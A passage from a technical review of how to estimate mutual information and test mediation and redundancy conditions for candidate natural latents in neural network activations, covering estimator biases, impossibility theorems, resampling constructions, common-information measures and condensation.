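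*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that in noiseless networks with units such as tanh, the true information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite list of inputs. For the 4,096 inputs, it is 12 bits throughout training, and the binned estimates approach 12 bits as the bins shrink. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier curves had measured clustering. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together, so more of them fall into the same bins.

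Goldfeld and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement, making the noise part of the network. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors without noise, about as many with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of 0.5. Knowing the noise distribution also makes it possible to guarantee a limit on the estimation error, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units. In one experiment, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) would have required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples didn't change the result.

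*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression again, using bins and noise levels that adapt to the activations. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) analysed quantised networks, whose activations can take only a limited number of values, so the information can be calculated exactly. The network itself defines these bins, which makes them the least arbitrary choice.

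A test for natural latents could give misleading results if training pushes the units towards their limits. The binned activations would then take fewer values and become easier to predict, so the redundancy errors would fall during training even if the blocks had not come to share any new information.

### Binning and Gaussian formulas

The simplest estimator counts how often each combination of bins occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. It assumes that there are enough inputs to fill the cells of the table. If there aren't, chance coincidences look like dependence. When X1 and X2 are really independent given Λ, the estimated mediation error is too high by roughly

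(K1 − 1)(K2 − 1)L / (2N ln 2) bits,

where K1 and K2 are the numbers of bins for the two observables, L is the number of values of the latent and N is the number of inputs. For 8 bins each, a latent with 8 values and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.03 bits. If each observable is instead a block of five units reduced to their signs, there are 32 bins each, and the excess is more than half a bit.

Estimates of the redundancy error are biased in the opposite direction. When nearly every input has its own combination of bins in X1, that combination identifies the input, so the estimate of H(Λ|X1) is close to zero regardless of the true value.

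The main advantage of bins is that they allow guarantees. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) constructs intervals for variables with a finite number of values, based on how far the observed frequencies could be from the true probabilities. These intervals are useful only when that distance is small, which requires many more inputs than cells. They also apply only to the binned variables, so they can't rule out dependence that the bins hide.

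If the activations are jointly Gaussian, their covariances contain everything the researcher needs. The researcher first subtracts from X1 and X2 whatever a linear regression on Λ predicts, then finds the canonical correlations ρi between the remainders, which are the correlations between the best-matched pairs of directions in the two blocks. The mediation error is

I(X1;X2|Λ) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρi²)

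Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested the version of this formula without a latent. It was accurate for Gaussian data but failed when they cubed one of the variables. When two 500-dimensional variables depended on each other nonlinearly, the estimate kept growing as they included more pairs of directions.

The formula can also miss dependence completely. Suppose two activations have random, unrelated signs, but both have large magnitudes when the photograph has high contrast. Their correlation is zero, although each gives information about the magnitude of the other. Chance correlations make the formula overestimate dependence. For two independent blocks of 100 units each and 10,000 inputs, they add about 0.7 bits to the estimate.

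Very strong dependence is hard to measure even when the data are exactly Gaussian. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that a correlation one millionth below 1 corresponds to about 9.5 bits of mutual information, and that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can barely distinguish such a correlation from 1. The two thermometers' readings have exactly this correlation. In Foresti and colleagues' low-dimensional tests, estimates tended to level off near 9.5 bits.

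### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid both bins and Gaussian assumptions. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. In its conditional form, it finds the distance from each input to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting X1, X2 and Λ together. It then counts how many inputs lie within this distance when it compares only X1 and Λ (n1Λ), only X2 and Λ (n2Λ), or only Λ (nΛ). The estimate, in nats, is the average over all inputs of

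ψ(k) − ψ(n1Λ) − ψ(n2Λ) + ψ(nΛ),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. If X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, the terms cancel on average. The method assumes that the distribution is roughly constant within each neighbourhood.

Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, extended the method to data that mix discrete and continuous variables. They also proved that, for a fixed number of samples, their estimate tends to zero as the conditioning variable gains dimensions, if the new dimensions keep adding information. When Λ has many dimensions, it mostly determines the distances, so the nearest inputs are the same in all the comparisons. The four counts are then equal and the terms cancel, whether or not X1 and X2 are independent.

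This is a serious problem for natural latents because the mediation error conditions on Λ and the stochastic redundancy errors condition on whole blocks of units. If Λ and both blocks have hundreds of dimensions, all three error estimates could be close to zero for a latent that satisfies none of the conditions.

### Neural estimators

A neural estimator trains a second network, called a critic, to distinguish true pairs of X1 and X2 from shuffled ones. The better the critic can do this, the more information X1 and X2 must share. MINE and InfoNCE are common versions, and both are designed to give lower bounds, because a critic that misses some of the dependence gives too low a value.

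An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares at once, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proved that under some conditions the variance of estimators such as MINE grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

A third method, MINDE, trains diffusion models to remove noise from data and uses them to calculate the shared information. Foresti and colleagues tested it on 64-dimensional variables that shared 128 nats. Its estimate was about 100 nats when the variables were Gaussian, but only about 50 after the researchers reshaped each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the true information unchanged.

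Foresti and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of images that shared only their class. The true information ranged from 0 to 3.3 bits. They used raw images of handwritten digits, and photographs that a trained network had reduced to 16 or 512 numbers. The table gives each method's largest error in bits. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method.

| Method | Raw digits (784 pixels) | Photographs, 512 numbers | Photographs, 16 numbers |
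|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.01 |
| WKL | too slow | too slow | 3.3 |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MINDE | 0.74 | unstable | 0.33 |

No method was best in all the experiments. These results support reducing each block to a few informative dimensions before estimating anything, even with a neural estimator. However, the reduction can discard dependence, so for mediation, a low estimate from the reduced blocks doesn't show that the full blocks are independent given the latent.

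Measuring mediation with a critic usually means subtracting one information estimate from another. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) does this for images of handwritten digits. It estimates the mediation error, with the nearby pixels as the latent, by taking the information the centre of an image shares with all the other pixels and subtracting the information the centre shares with the nearby pixels alone. But the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound. *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020) tested the subtraction on 80,000 samples where the true value was zero. The subtraction had more bias and variance than a direct method, and in one setting its median estimate was below −0.3, although the true quantity can't be negative.

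Neural estimators can also underestimate dependence that is spread across many weak signals. In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, two 500-dimensional variables shared 4 bits of information. When ten hidden variables carried these bits, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate, but with 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimate was still far too low at about 100,000 samples. We should expect the dependence that remains after conditioning on a good latent to be weak and scattered in this way, because the latent already accounts for the strong signals. An estimated mediation error near zero is therefore weak evidence that the latent mediates.

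### Comparing the losses of trained predictors

Another method uses ordinary predictors. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible value, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true value. On new data, the expected loss can't be lower than the conditional entropy of the value given the predictor's inputs. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proposed estimating mutual information as the difference between two such losses. For mediation, a researcher would train one network to predict X1 from Λ and another to predict X1 from Λ and X2. The reduction in loss from adding X2 is an estimate of I(X1;X2|Λ).

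This estimate can be wrong in either direction, because each loss is an upper bound. If the second network doesn't use X2, the improvement is zero and the latent appears to mediate perfectly. A researcher needs an upper bound on an error to show that it is small, because a lower bound of 0.01 bits is consistent with a true error of 10 bits.

Deterministic redundancy is much easier to estimate, because the expected loss of a single predictor is an upper bound on H(Λ|X1). Suppose a network predicts an 8-valued latent from X1 with an average loss of 0.2 bits on 10,000 new inputs. If the researcher keeps every predicted probability at or above 1/1,024, the loss on any input is at most 10 bits, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 0.12 bits at 95 per cent confidence. H(Λ|X1) is then at most 0.32 bits. This bound holds for any distribution of activations and however poor the predictor,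 provided the new inputs are independent draws from the same population.

Stochastic redundancy also has an upper bound if the researcher has added the latent's noise and therefore knows P(Λ|X1,X2). For any predictor Q of the latent from X1,

I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ the average of log₂[ P(Λ|X1,X2) / Q(Λ|X1) ]

This adapts a bound that *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reviews. The bound requires one of the conditional distributions to be known. For mediation, this is P(X1|X2,Λ), which a recording doesn't provide. *CLUB* (2020) extends a similar upper bound to unknown conditional distributions by learning an approximation, but the result is only as reliable as the approximation.

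### What samples alone cannot establish

Better estimators can't remove all these difficulties. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information with at least 99 per cent confidence for every possible distribution. With N samples, such a method will almost always return at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits, even if the variables share thousands of bits.

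The proof compares a variable that has an enormous number of possible values with a second variable, in which several times N² equally likely values replace the rare ones. A sample of size N from either variable will probably contain no repeats among the rare or replacement values, so the samples look the same. But the second variable has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. The method can't distinguish the two variables, so its lower bound for either must stay below this entropy to be valid for the second.

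Because of this limit, no one can prove from a million inputs, without further assumptions, that two blocks share 100 bits. A researcher could still show that mediation fails, since a lower bound of 1 bit may be enough.

Upper bounds are even harder to establish. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, proved that for any estimator, number of samples and margin, there are continuous variables whose true mutual information almost always exceeds the estimate by at least that margin. In their example, the variables are independent except in an event too rare to appear in the sample, when one nearly copies the other. The event adds more information the more exact the copy is. The dependence in the channel from the tiny mixtures example is hidden in the same way.

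Limiting the latent to a few values bounds the errors, but Pichler and colleagues give an example where a sample can still miss the dependence. They divide the range of a continuous activation X into a huge number of tiny intervals and assign one of K values to each interval at random. The assigned value Y is an exact function of X, so the two share log₂ K bits. But if no two sampled activations fall into the same interval, the values look like independent random numbers. The dependence is present for every input, but at a scale too fine for the sample to reveal.

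Smoothness assumptions can exclude such cases. Pichler and colleagues derived confidence limits for a histogram estimator, assuming a known range for the variables and a known limit on how steeply the density can change. The number of cells must be small compared with the number of samples. Dividing each of six units into ten intervals gives a million cells, which requires far more than a million inputs. The data can't confirm the smoothness assumption, so the researcher needs another reason to believe it, such as noise of a known size in the network.

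### Testing mediation as a hypothesis

A researcher might instead ask only whether the mediation error is exactly zero. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no useful general test of this exists when the latent is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects mediation at most 5 per cent of the time for every continuous distribution in which Λ mediates, it also rejects mediation at most 5 per cent of the time for every one in which Λ does not. Whatever the sample size, the test does no better than rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

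A real number can hold unlimited information, so we could take any latent that fails to mediate and change its digits far past the decimal point to encode X1. The new latent would mediate because it determines X1 almost exactly, but samples from it would look almost the same as samples from the old one. A test that must accept the new latent therefore has to accept the old one too.

The theorem doesn't apply to latents with a few discrete values. Shah and Peters note that a researcher can instead test for ordinary independence within each group of inputs that share a value. One way is to shuffle X2 among the inputs in a group many times and check whether X1 and X2 are more strongly related in the real data than in the shuffled data. This test is valid without assumptions about smoothness, which is a strong reason to prefer discrete latents with few values. If the researcher rounds a continuous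 latent to get discrete values, the test applies to the rounded latent, which may leave some dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained.

For continuous latents, Shah and Peters propose predicting single activations X1 and X2 from Λ by regression, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N. It can miss dependence that doesn't show up as correlation, such as the shared contrast in the earlier example.

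Even with a valid test of mediation, the researcher still has to estimate the size of the mediation error. The error in a real network is almost never exactly zero, so a powerful test will reject mediation once the sample is large enough. Failure to reject may just mean that the sample was too small.

### A procedure for reporting the errors

Researchers can check their error estimates on pairs of images from the same class, where the correct answer is known. Foresti et al. and Abdelaleem et al. both use such pairs to test estimators of mutual information. If someone picks one of ten digits at random and independently samples two images of it, the images share only the digit, which is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. As long as every image is unambiguous, the digit is an exact natural latent over the pair. A researcher can run the network on both images, use the activations for the first as X1 and those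 for the second as X2, and check whether the estimated mediation error of the digit is close to zero.

The check also needs a case where the true error is not zero, because an estimator that always returns zero would pass the first case. In a separate experiment, Foresti and colleagues made the brightnesses of paired images depend on each other by a known amount. If a researcher adds this dependence to the digit pairs, the digit's mediation error should rise by that amount, provided that the activations preserve brightness.

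A careful report of the errors could then follow these steps:

1. Choose the bin width or noise level before computing the errors, and state it relative to the standard deviation of each activation. If the network is quantised, use its own levels.
2. Repeat the estimates with bins or noise several times larger and several times smaller, and report all the results.
3. Run the same estimator on data with a known answer, using the same number of inputs and units. Include a case in which the remaining dependence consists of many weak signals.
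4. Check how the estimates change with the number of inputs. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into up to ten equal parts, estimate the information in each part, and extrapolate to an infinite sample if the trend is a straight line. If it isn't, they report that the estimation failed. For 16,384 pairs of noisy digits, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.
5. Give an interval for each error, and say whether the estimate is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither. List the errors of the trivial latents next to it, because a small error can still be uninformative.

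## Searching for a latent that is not known in advance

A researcher needs a candidate latent before they can report its errors. When a reader of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to find natural latents in the language model Llama, one of the paper's authors replied that people will typically pick out some internal signal by any method they like, then check it against the conditions. That works if a good candidate turns up. If every candidate fails, the researcher can't tell whether the observables have no natural latent or the guesses were bad. A search method is useful if it can find candidates nobody thought of or show that no natural latent exists.

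### Resampling every observable

The 2024 post constructs a latent from the distribution of the observables alone:

1. Draw a value for every observable, X1, …, Xn.
2. For each Xi, draw a new value X′i from the distribution of Xi given the original values of all the other observables.
3. Put the new values together and treat the result, X′, as the latent.

Suppose three patches of a photograph all show the same lighting, which is bright or dim, and each patch also has 5 bits of private detail. Redrawing the first patch preserves its lighting, because the other two patches also show it, but replaces its private detail with new, unrelated detail. The same happens to the other patches. X′ therefore contains three copies of the lighting and 15 bits of noise, and the lighting is the only information it carries about the original photograph.

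For this latent, redundancy is the only condition that needs checking. X′j has the same relation to the other observables, X−j, as Xj does, so H(X−j|Xj) = H(X−j|X′j). The stochastic redundancy error is therefore

I(X′;X−j|Xj) = H(X−j|X′j) − H(X−j|Xj,X′)

Knowing all of X′ leaves no more uncertainty about X−j than knowing X′j alone, so this quantity is at least H(X−j|X′) − H(X−j|Xj,X′). That difference equals I(Xj;X−j|X′), the dependence between Xj and the rest that remains given X′.

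The main theorem compares X′ with every other latent. If some latent over three observables has a mediation error of εm and strong redundancy errors of at most εr, both in the stochastic form, then the redundancy errors of X′ are at most

9εm + 7εr

The post calls this competitive optimality. X′ may not be the best latent, but there is a limit to how much worse than the best it can be. So if X′ does badly, no other latent can do very well.

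The proof needs at least three observables, because it starts by showing that each observable nearly mediates between two others:

I(X1;X2|X3) ≤ εm + εr

With more than three observables, the same steps add more error terms, so a researcher who wants these constants should group the observables into three blocks. The post carries no correction, and a spot check on Gaussian variables agreed with it. In 2025, Gillen and Harwood found a flaw in a different theorem, about resampling a latent that is already known. That flaw doesn't arise here because each redrawn observable has exactly the same joint distribution with the others as the original did.

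To see how the theorem rules out latents, suppose the first two patches also show parts of one bicycle, which is red or blue, while the third shows only wall. Each bicycle patch keeps its colour when redrawn, because the other one shows it, so X′ contains the colour as well as the lighting. The colour can't be inferred from the wall patch, so X′ has a redundancy error of 1 bit. By the theorem, 9εm + 7εr is at least 1 for every latent over the three patches, so no latent can have both errors below 1/16 of a bit.

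The first step of the proof gives a much stronger result here. Given the wall, the bicycle patches still share the 1 bit of colour, so εm + εr is at least 1 and every latent has at least one error of half a bit or more. This argument doesn't need X′.

### What resampling would require from a network

Resampling is easy when a formula gives the distribution, but for activations the researcher has to learn it. Three blocks of 500 units require training three generative models, each producing realistic values for one block's 500 units given the other 1,000. The theorem assumes exact conditional distributions and does not account for errors in these models.

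Recordings can't replace the generative models, because in 10,000 recorded inputs, each combination of values for two blocks will almost certainly occur only once. The only recorded value for the third block is then the one it already had, so drawing from the recordings would return X′ = X. Perfect generative models would also return X′ = X if any two blocks identify the input, as large blocks that receive the whole image usually do.

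The output, X′, is also awkward to use. It consists of 1,500 numbers, most of them noise. Estimating its errors requires conditioning on whole blocks, where nearest-neighbour and neural estimators are least reliable. X′ also satisfies at most the stochastic conditions, so the researcher would still need to extract the part that each block determines.

The author once saw this kind of calculation as the central use of the theory, but now considers it useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a system. For activations, I(X1;X2|X3) is an easier first check because it requires no resampling.

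### Looking for triples

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proposed searching datasets for three variables that each mediate between the other two, as the stochastic conditions require, and then computing the deterministic constraint that the three share. They left the details open, but a workable version for recorded activations could go as follows:

1. Estimate the mutual information between every pair of variables, and keep the pairs that share a substantial amount.
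2. For every three variables A, B and C that form three such pairs, estimate I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A).
3. Keep the triples for which all three values are small compared with what the pairs share.
4. In each remaining triple, look for a function of one variable that the other two also determine.

The first step avoids most of the computation, because a layer of 1,000 units has about 166 million triples but only 499,500 pairs. If each unit shares substantial information with at most 20 others, no more than about 63,000 triples remain.

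Step 3 makes a comparison because a fixed threshold can select the wrong triples. Take three Gaussian activations with the same correlation between each pair. If the correlation is 0.99, each pair shares 2.8 bits, of which 0.2 bits remain once the third activation is known. If the correlation is 0.1, each pair shares only 0.007 bits, of which 0.006 bits remain. Requiring the remaining information to be below 0.01 bits would reject the first triple, whose activations are nearly copies of each other, and accept the second, whose activations have almost nothing in common.

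Step 4 is necessary because a variable in the triple may contain information that the other two don't. Suppose two thermostats both switch on below 20 degrees and a thermometer shows the exact temperature. Each of the three mediates between the other two, so the thermometer reading is a stochastic natural latent over the thermostats. But both thermostats are on at 10 degrees and at 15, so the only information they share with the thermometer is whether the temperature is below 20.

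The 2026 theorem guarantees that an approximate constraint exists, but the researcher still has to find it. For a variable with eight values, a computer can try all 4,140 ways of grouping them. With 20 values there are about 52 trillion groupings, so the researcher needs an optimiser.

A search among single units will tend to find small latents and accidental copies. The constant and the two copies of the observables described in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* are useful controls. A triple is interesting only if its constraint has clearly lower errors than these controls do.

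### Maximising information about each observable

An optimiser needs a single quantity to improve, but a natural latent has at least three errors. In the forum post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, Daniel C argues that if the latent's entropy is fixed, maximising the sum of its mutual informations with the observables, Σ I(Xi;Λ), minimises both the mediation and redundancy errors.

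The reason is clearest for a latent that is a function of the observables. Let TC(X) be the total dependence between the observables, which for two of them is I(X1;X2). Then

mediation error = TC(X) + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

sum of redundancy errors = n·H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

The data fix TC(X), and the researcher fixes H(Λ). Raising the sum of mutual informations is then the only way to lower either error, and it lowers both by the same amount. The table applies the formulas to the two-block example from the start, where X1 and X2 share 1 bit:

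| Candidate latent | H(Λ) | Σ I(Xi;Λ) | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether X1 is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block label | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Among the 1-bit latents, the block label has the highest sum and the lowest errors. X1 has a higher sum, but only because it has more entropy, so the sum can't be used to compare latents with different entropies. Daniel C's argument sets a maximum entropy for mediation and a minimum for redundancy, and the two agree only when the entropy equals the chosen value. If the latent contains noise, the first formula gives only an upper limit on the mediation error, and the latent with the highest sum may not be the best mediator.

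A researcher could train one network to read the activations of all the blocks and output one of, say, eight labels, and train a separate predictor for each block to guess the label from that block. Each predictor's loss is an upper bound on H(Λ|Xi), so H(Λ) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Xi;Λ). If the researcher measures the losses on new inputs, a weak predictor can therefore make a latent look worse than it is but not better. TC(X) is the same for every candidate, so the researcher needs to estimate it only at the end, to check whether the best latent mediates.

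The same objective can help turn a stochastic latent from the triple search into a deterministic one. Daniel C suggests setting the new latent's entropy equal to the old one's information about the observables, then maximising the sum. If the new latent has as much information as the old one about each observable and about all of them together, its mediation error is the same, and its deterministic redundancy errors equal the old latent's stochastic redundancy errors. For the thermostats, the target entropy is that of "on or off", however precise the thermometer is. He didn't prove that a latent with all these properties always exists.

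A commenter on an early post about minimal latents had suggested a different loss, for a network that receives the observables and outputs Λ:

loss = mediation error + β · I(X;Λ)

The first term trains the network to find an output that makes its inputs independent of one another. The second, weighted by β, penalises the network for keeping more information than this requires. In the two-block example, the loss is β for the block label, 1 for a constant and 2β for X1, so the label has the lowest loss when β is below 1.

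The commenter proposed trying this on pictures of cats or on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists already know how to summarise. The results could then be compared with the variables that people and other networks use. Computing the distributions exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset every time the loss is evaluated, but the commenter expected samples to be enough.

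This loss has no redundancy term, so minimising it gives a small mediator whether or not a natural latent exists, and the researcher has to test redundancy afterwards. It also requires an estimate of the mediation error at every step. Neural estimators often miss weak, scattered dependence, so training could favour outputs that leave the dependence the estimator can't detect. Maximising the sum of mutual informations is safer for this reason.

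### The largest redund and the smallest mediator

A researcher using either objective has to choose how much entropy the latent should have. Daniel C describes how this choice affects mediation and redundancy. Until the latent has as much entropy as the largest redund, adding more can improve mediation without worsening redundancy. Once it has more entropy than the smallest mediator, adding more only worsens redundancy. Between these two points, improving one condition worsens the other, and an approximate natural latent exists when this range is narrow.

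The largest redund contains every other redund. If two variables can each be read off from any observable, so can the pair, so combining the largest redund with another redund can't add information. There may be no mediator that every other mediator contains. For example, if X1 and X2 are fair bits that differ 10 per cent of the time, each is a mediator, but the only thing both determine is a constant, which is not a mediator.

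Information theorists defined measures of both extremes in the 1970s. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces the history. The Gács-Körner common information, K, is the entropy of the largest redund. Karakasis and Saad illustrate it with two traffic cameras that use different sets of labels. One uses "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs, and the most detailed labels they always agree on are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

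Wyner's common information, C, is the least information about the observables that a mediator can contain:

C = min I(X1,X2;Λ), over all Λ with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

The mutual information always lies between the two, so K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C. The distances between them are errors of natural latents:

- I(X1;X2) − K is the mediation error of the largest redund.
- C − I(X1;X2) is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors of the smallest mediator.

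An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if K, the mutual information and C are all equal, and it is enough for either K or C to equal the mutual information. If K equals it, the largest redund has no mediation error and so is a natural latent. If C equals it, the smallest mediator has no redundancy error and so is a stochastic natural latent, and in the exact case a deterministic one must then exist too. The three quantities are far apart for the two fair bits that differ 10 per cent of the time, with K = 0, a mutual information of 0.53 bits and C = 0.87 bits. The smallest mediator for these bits is a hidden fair bit that each of them copies with an error rate of about 5 per cent.

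The two quantities also have a practical meaning in data compression, which *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) uses to design an image codec. Suppose we store X1 and X2 in three files, one shared and one private to each. C is the size of the smallest shared file that keeps total storage as low as possible. K is the size of the largest shared file that lets someone get only X1, or only X2, without downloading anything unnecessary. With an exact natural latent, the same shared file meets both conditions.

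De Andrade and colleagues trained a codec of this kind for pairs of computer vision tasks from six benchmarks, and it consistently needed less data than coding each task separately. They expect a noticeable gap between K and C in practice, so their training objective lets the user choose between saving storage and saving downloads. The expected gap suggests that exact natural latents are rare for such tasks, though the codec shares only what the tasks need and allows some loss of accuracy.

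### Why the largest redund is usually zero

K is easy to compute for a table of probabilities. Occupied cells in the same row or column get the same label, and K is the entropy of the resulting labels. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of occupied cells. For more than two observables, Karakasis and Saad describe a result that lets us find the largest redund of the first two, then the largest redund of that and the third, and so on.

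With continuous data, noise usually joins all the cells into a single block, so K is zero. Karakasis and Saad give a test based on the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. Under mild conditions, K is above zero only if the maximal correlation equals 1. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation is |ρ|. The two thermometers from the previous section share about 9.5 bits, but their correlation is slightly below 1, so K is zero.

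A softer version of this test uses more than one pair of functions. Any joint table decomposes into pairs of functions, one of each observable, with correlations σ1, σ2 and so on in decreasing order. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that the functions with σ = 1 together give the largest redund. The two-block table has one such pair, the block label, and every other correlation is zero. The thermometers' correlations are the powers of ρ, which fall so slowly that the 10,000th is still about 0.99. A sharp drop after a few correlations close to 1 is therefore a sign of a discrete natural latent. When the decline is slow, the researcher must choose how finely to divide a continuous one.

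Another approach is to allow a small error from the start. Karakasis and Saad review one such relaxation, which maximizes the entropy of f(X1) over functions f, subject to H(f(X1)|X2) ≤ δ. The constraint is the deterministic redundancy condition with an error of δ. For the thermometers, this would find the temperature to some number of digits, with more digits for a larger δ.

### Neural versions

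The Gács-Körner variational autoencoder looks for the largest redund in high-dimensional data. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, start with pairs of observations, such as two images of the same object, and train the model as follows:

1. Each observation has its own encoder, which outputs a common part and a unique part.
2. A penalty pushes the two encoders to produce the same distribution for the common part.
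3. A decoder reconstructs each observation from its unique part and a common part taken at random from either encoder.
4. A higher price on information in the unique parts encourages the model to put whatever it can into the common part.

They proved that this recovers the common information if the networks can represent any function, and tested it on computer-generated images of simple objects. The two images in each pair had the same object size, shape and viewing angle, but independently chosen colours for the floor, the wall and the object. The shared properties are therefore an exact natural latent, with 8.9 bits. The table gives the information, in bits, that Kleinman and colleagues could read out of each part:

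| Property | True entropy | Common part | Unique part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Floor colour | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |

The separation is almost perfect. All the experiments together took about three days on a single graphics processor. The model was less successful at measuring the total information in the common part, which it estimated from the training loss as 15.0 bits. Kleinman and colleagues warn that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information. The accurate figures in the table come from predictors of the known properties, which a researcher searching for an unknown latent wouldn't have.

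They also tried video, where the true answer was unknown. The estimated common information between two frames generally fell as the frames got further apart. It rose again for the last frame, perhaps because the animated character often returns close to its starting position.

It is unclear how well this would work for activations with only an approximate natural latent. Kleinman and colleagues relaxed the definition so that the common part may contain noise, as long as both observations give it exactly the same distribution. But if every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, that distribution has to be the same for all values, and the common information is still zero. In practice, training still produces a latent because it only penalises disagreement between the encoders instead of forbidding it. The size of the latent depends on the strength of this penalty, so the researcher should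 vary the penalty. Training also doesn't force the two unique parts to be independent, so mediation needs a separate test.

Wyner's measure has neural versions too. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) uses one common latent and a local latent for each observable, but puts the extra penalty on the common latent. Raising the penalty moves details specific to one observable into its local latent, until the common latent is close to the smallest mediator. If the penalty is too high, the model no longer fits the data. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (2024) develops faster algorithms for the same quantity and uses them to cluster unlabeled data from several kinds of source.

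Running both kinds of model on the same two blocks would help show whether the blocks have a natural latent. If the common part from the first model and the common latent from the second can each be predicted from the other, the largest redund and the smallest mediator nearly coincide, and either is a good candidate for a natural latent. If the common latent contains much more information than the common part, the blocks probably have no natural latent.

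### When no single latent serves every observable

The three patches with the bicycle and the wall have no strong natural latent, but all three share lighting and two share colour. Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, describes such cases by assigning a separate latent to each set of observables that share something.

Each observable must be recoverable from the latents assigned to the sets that contain it. A description's score on any group of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, with each latent's entropy taken conditional on the latents of larger sets. The score can't be lower than the group's joint entropy, and in a perfect condensation the two are equal for every group.

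A perfect condensation of the three patches assigns lighting to all of them, colour to the two bicycle patches and 5 bits of private detail to each patch. The wall's score is then 1 + 5 = 6 bits, which is its entropy. If we assigned lighting and colour to all three patches as a single latent, the wall's score would be 7 bits, because it would include the bicycle's colour, which the wall doesn't show.

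A March 2026 comparison of the two theories proves that they are closely related. For any group of observables in an approximate condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form an approximate weak natural latent, which can be recovered when any one observable is missing. In the example, lighting and colour together are a weak natural latent over all three patches, because any two patches include at least one that shows the bicycle. If no smaller set of observables within the group shares anything of its own, the result is a strong natural latent. Conversely, a strong natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, in which the latent belongs to all the observables and everything else is private.

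Condensation also has a theorem about agreement between models, but it is weaker for latents that belong to smaller sets. In two perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents of all larger sets. Two models of the patches must therefore agree about lighting, but one could replace colour with a variable that is true if the bicycle is red in bright light or blue in dim light, and false otherwise, since that variable and the lighting together determine the colour.

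This search is harder than the search for a single latent because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional observable. Ten blocks have 1,023 non-empty sets, and 24 blocks have almost 17 million. For image patches, a researcher could consider only sets of neighbouring patches, but there is no similarly obvious way to narrow down the sets of units in a layer.

Perfect condensation also requires each observable on its own to reveal every latent assigned to it, which is too strict for many kinds of data. Eisenstat has proposed a looser version in which recovering a latent may take several of its observables. It covers cases such as a bag of biased dice where each observable is the sum of two dice and each die contributes to many sums. He is still looking for less artificial examples. Images are difficult because a tree and one of its branches are close in scale, so an observer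 may need to see the branch to work out the tree's shape. This makes the two latents hard to separate.

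## Toy computations worked through with numbers

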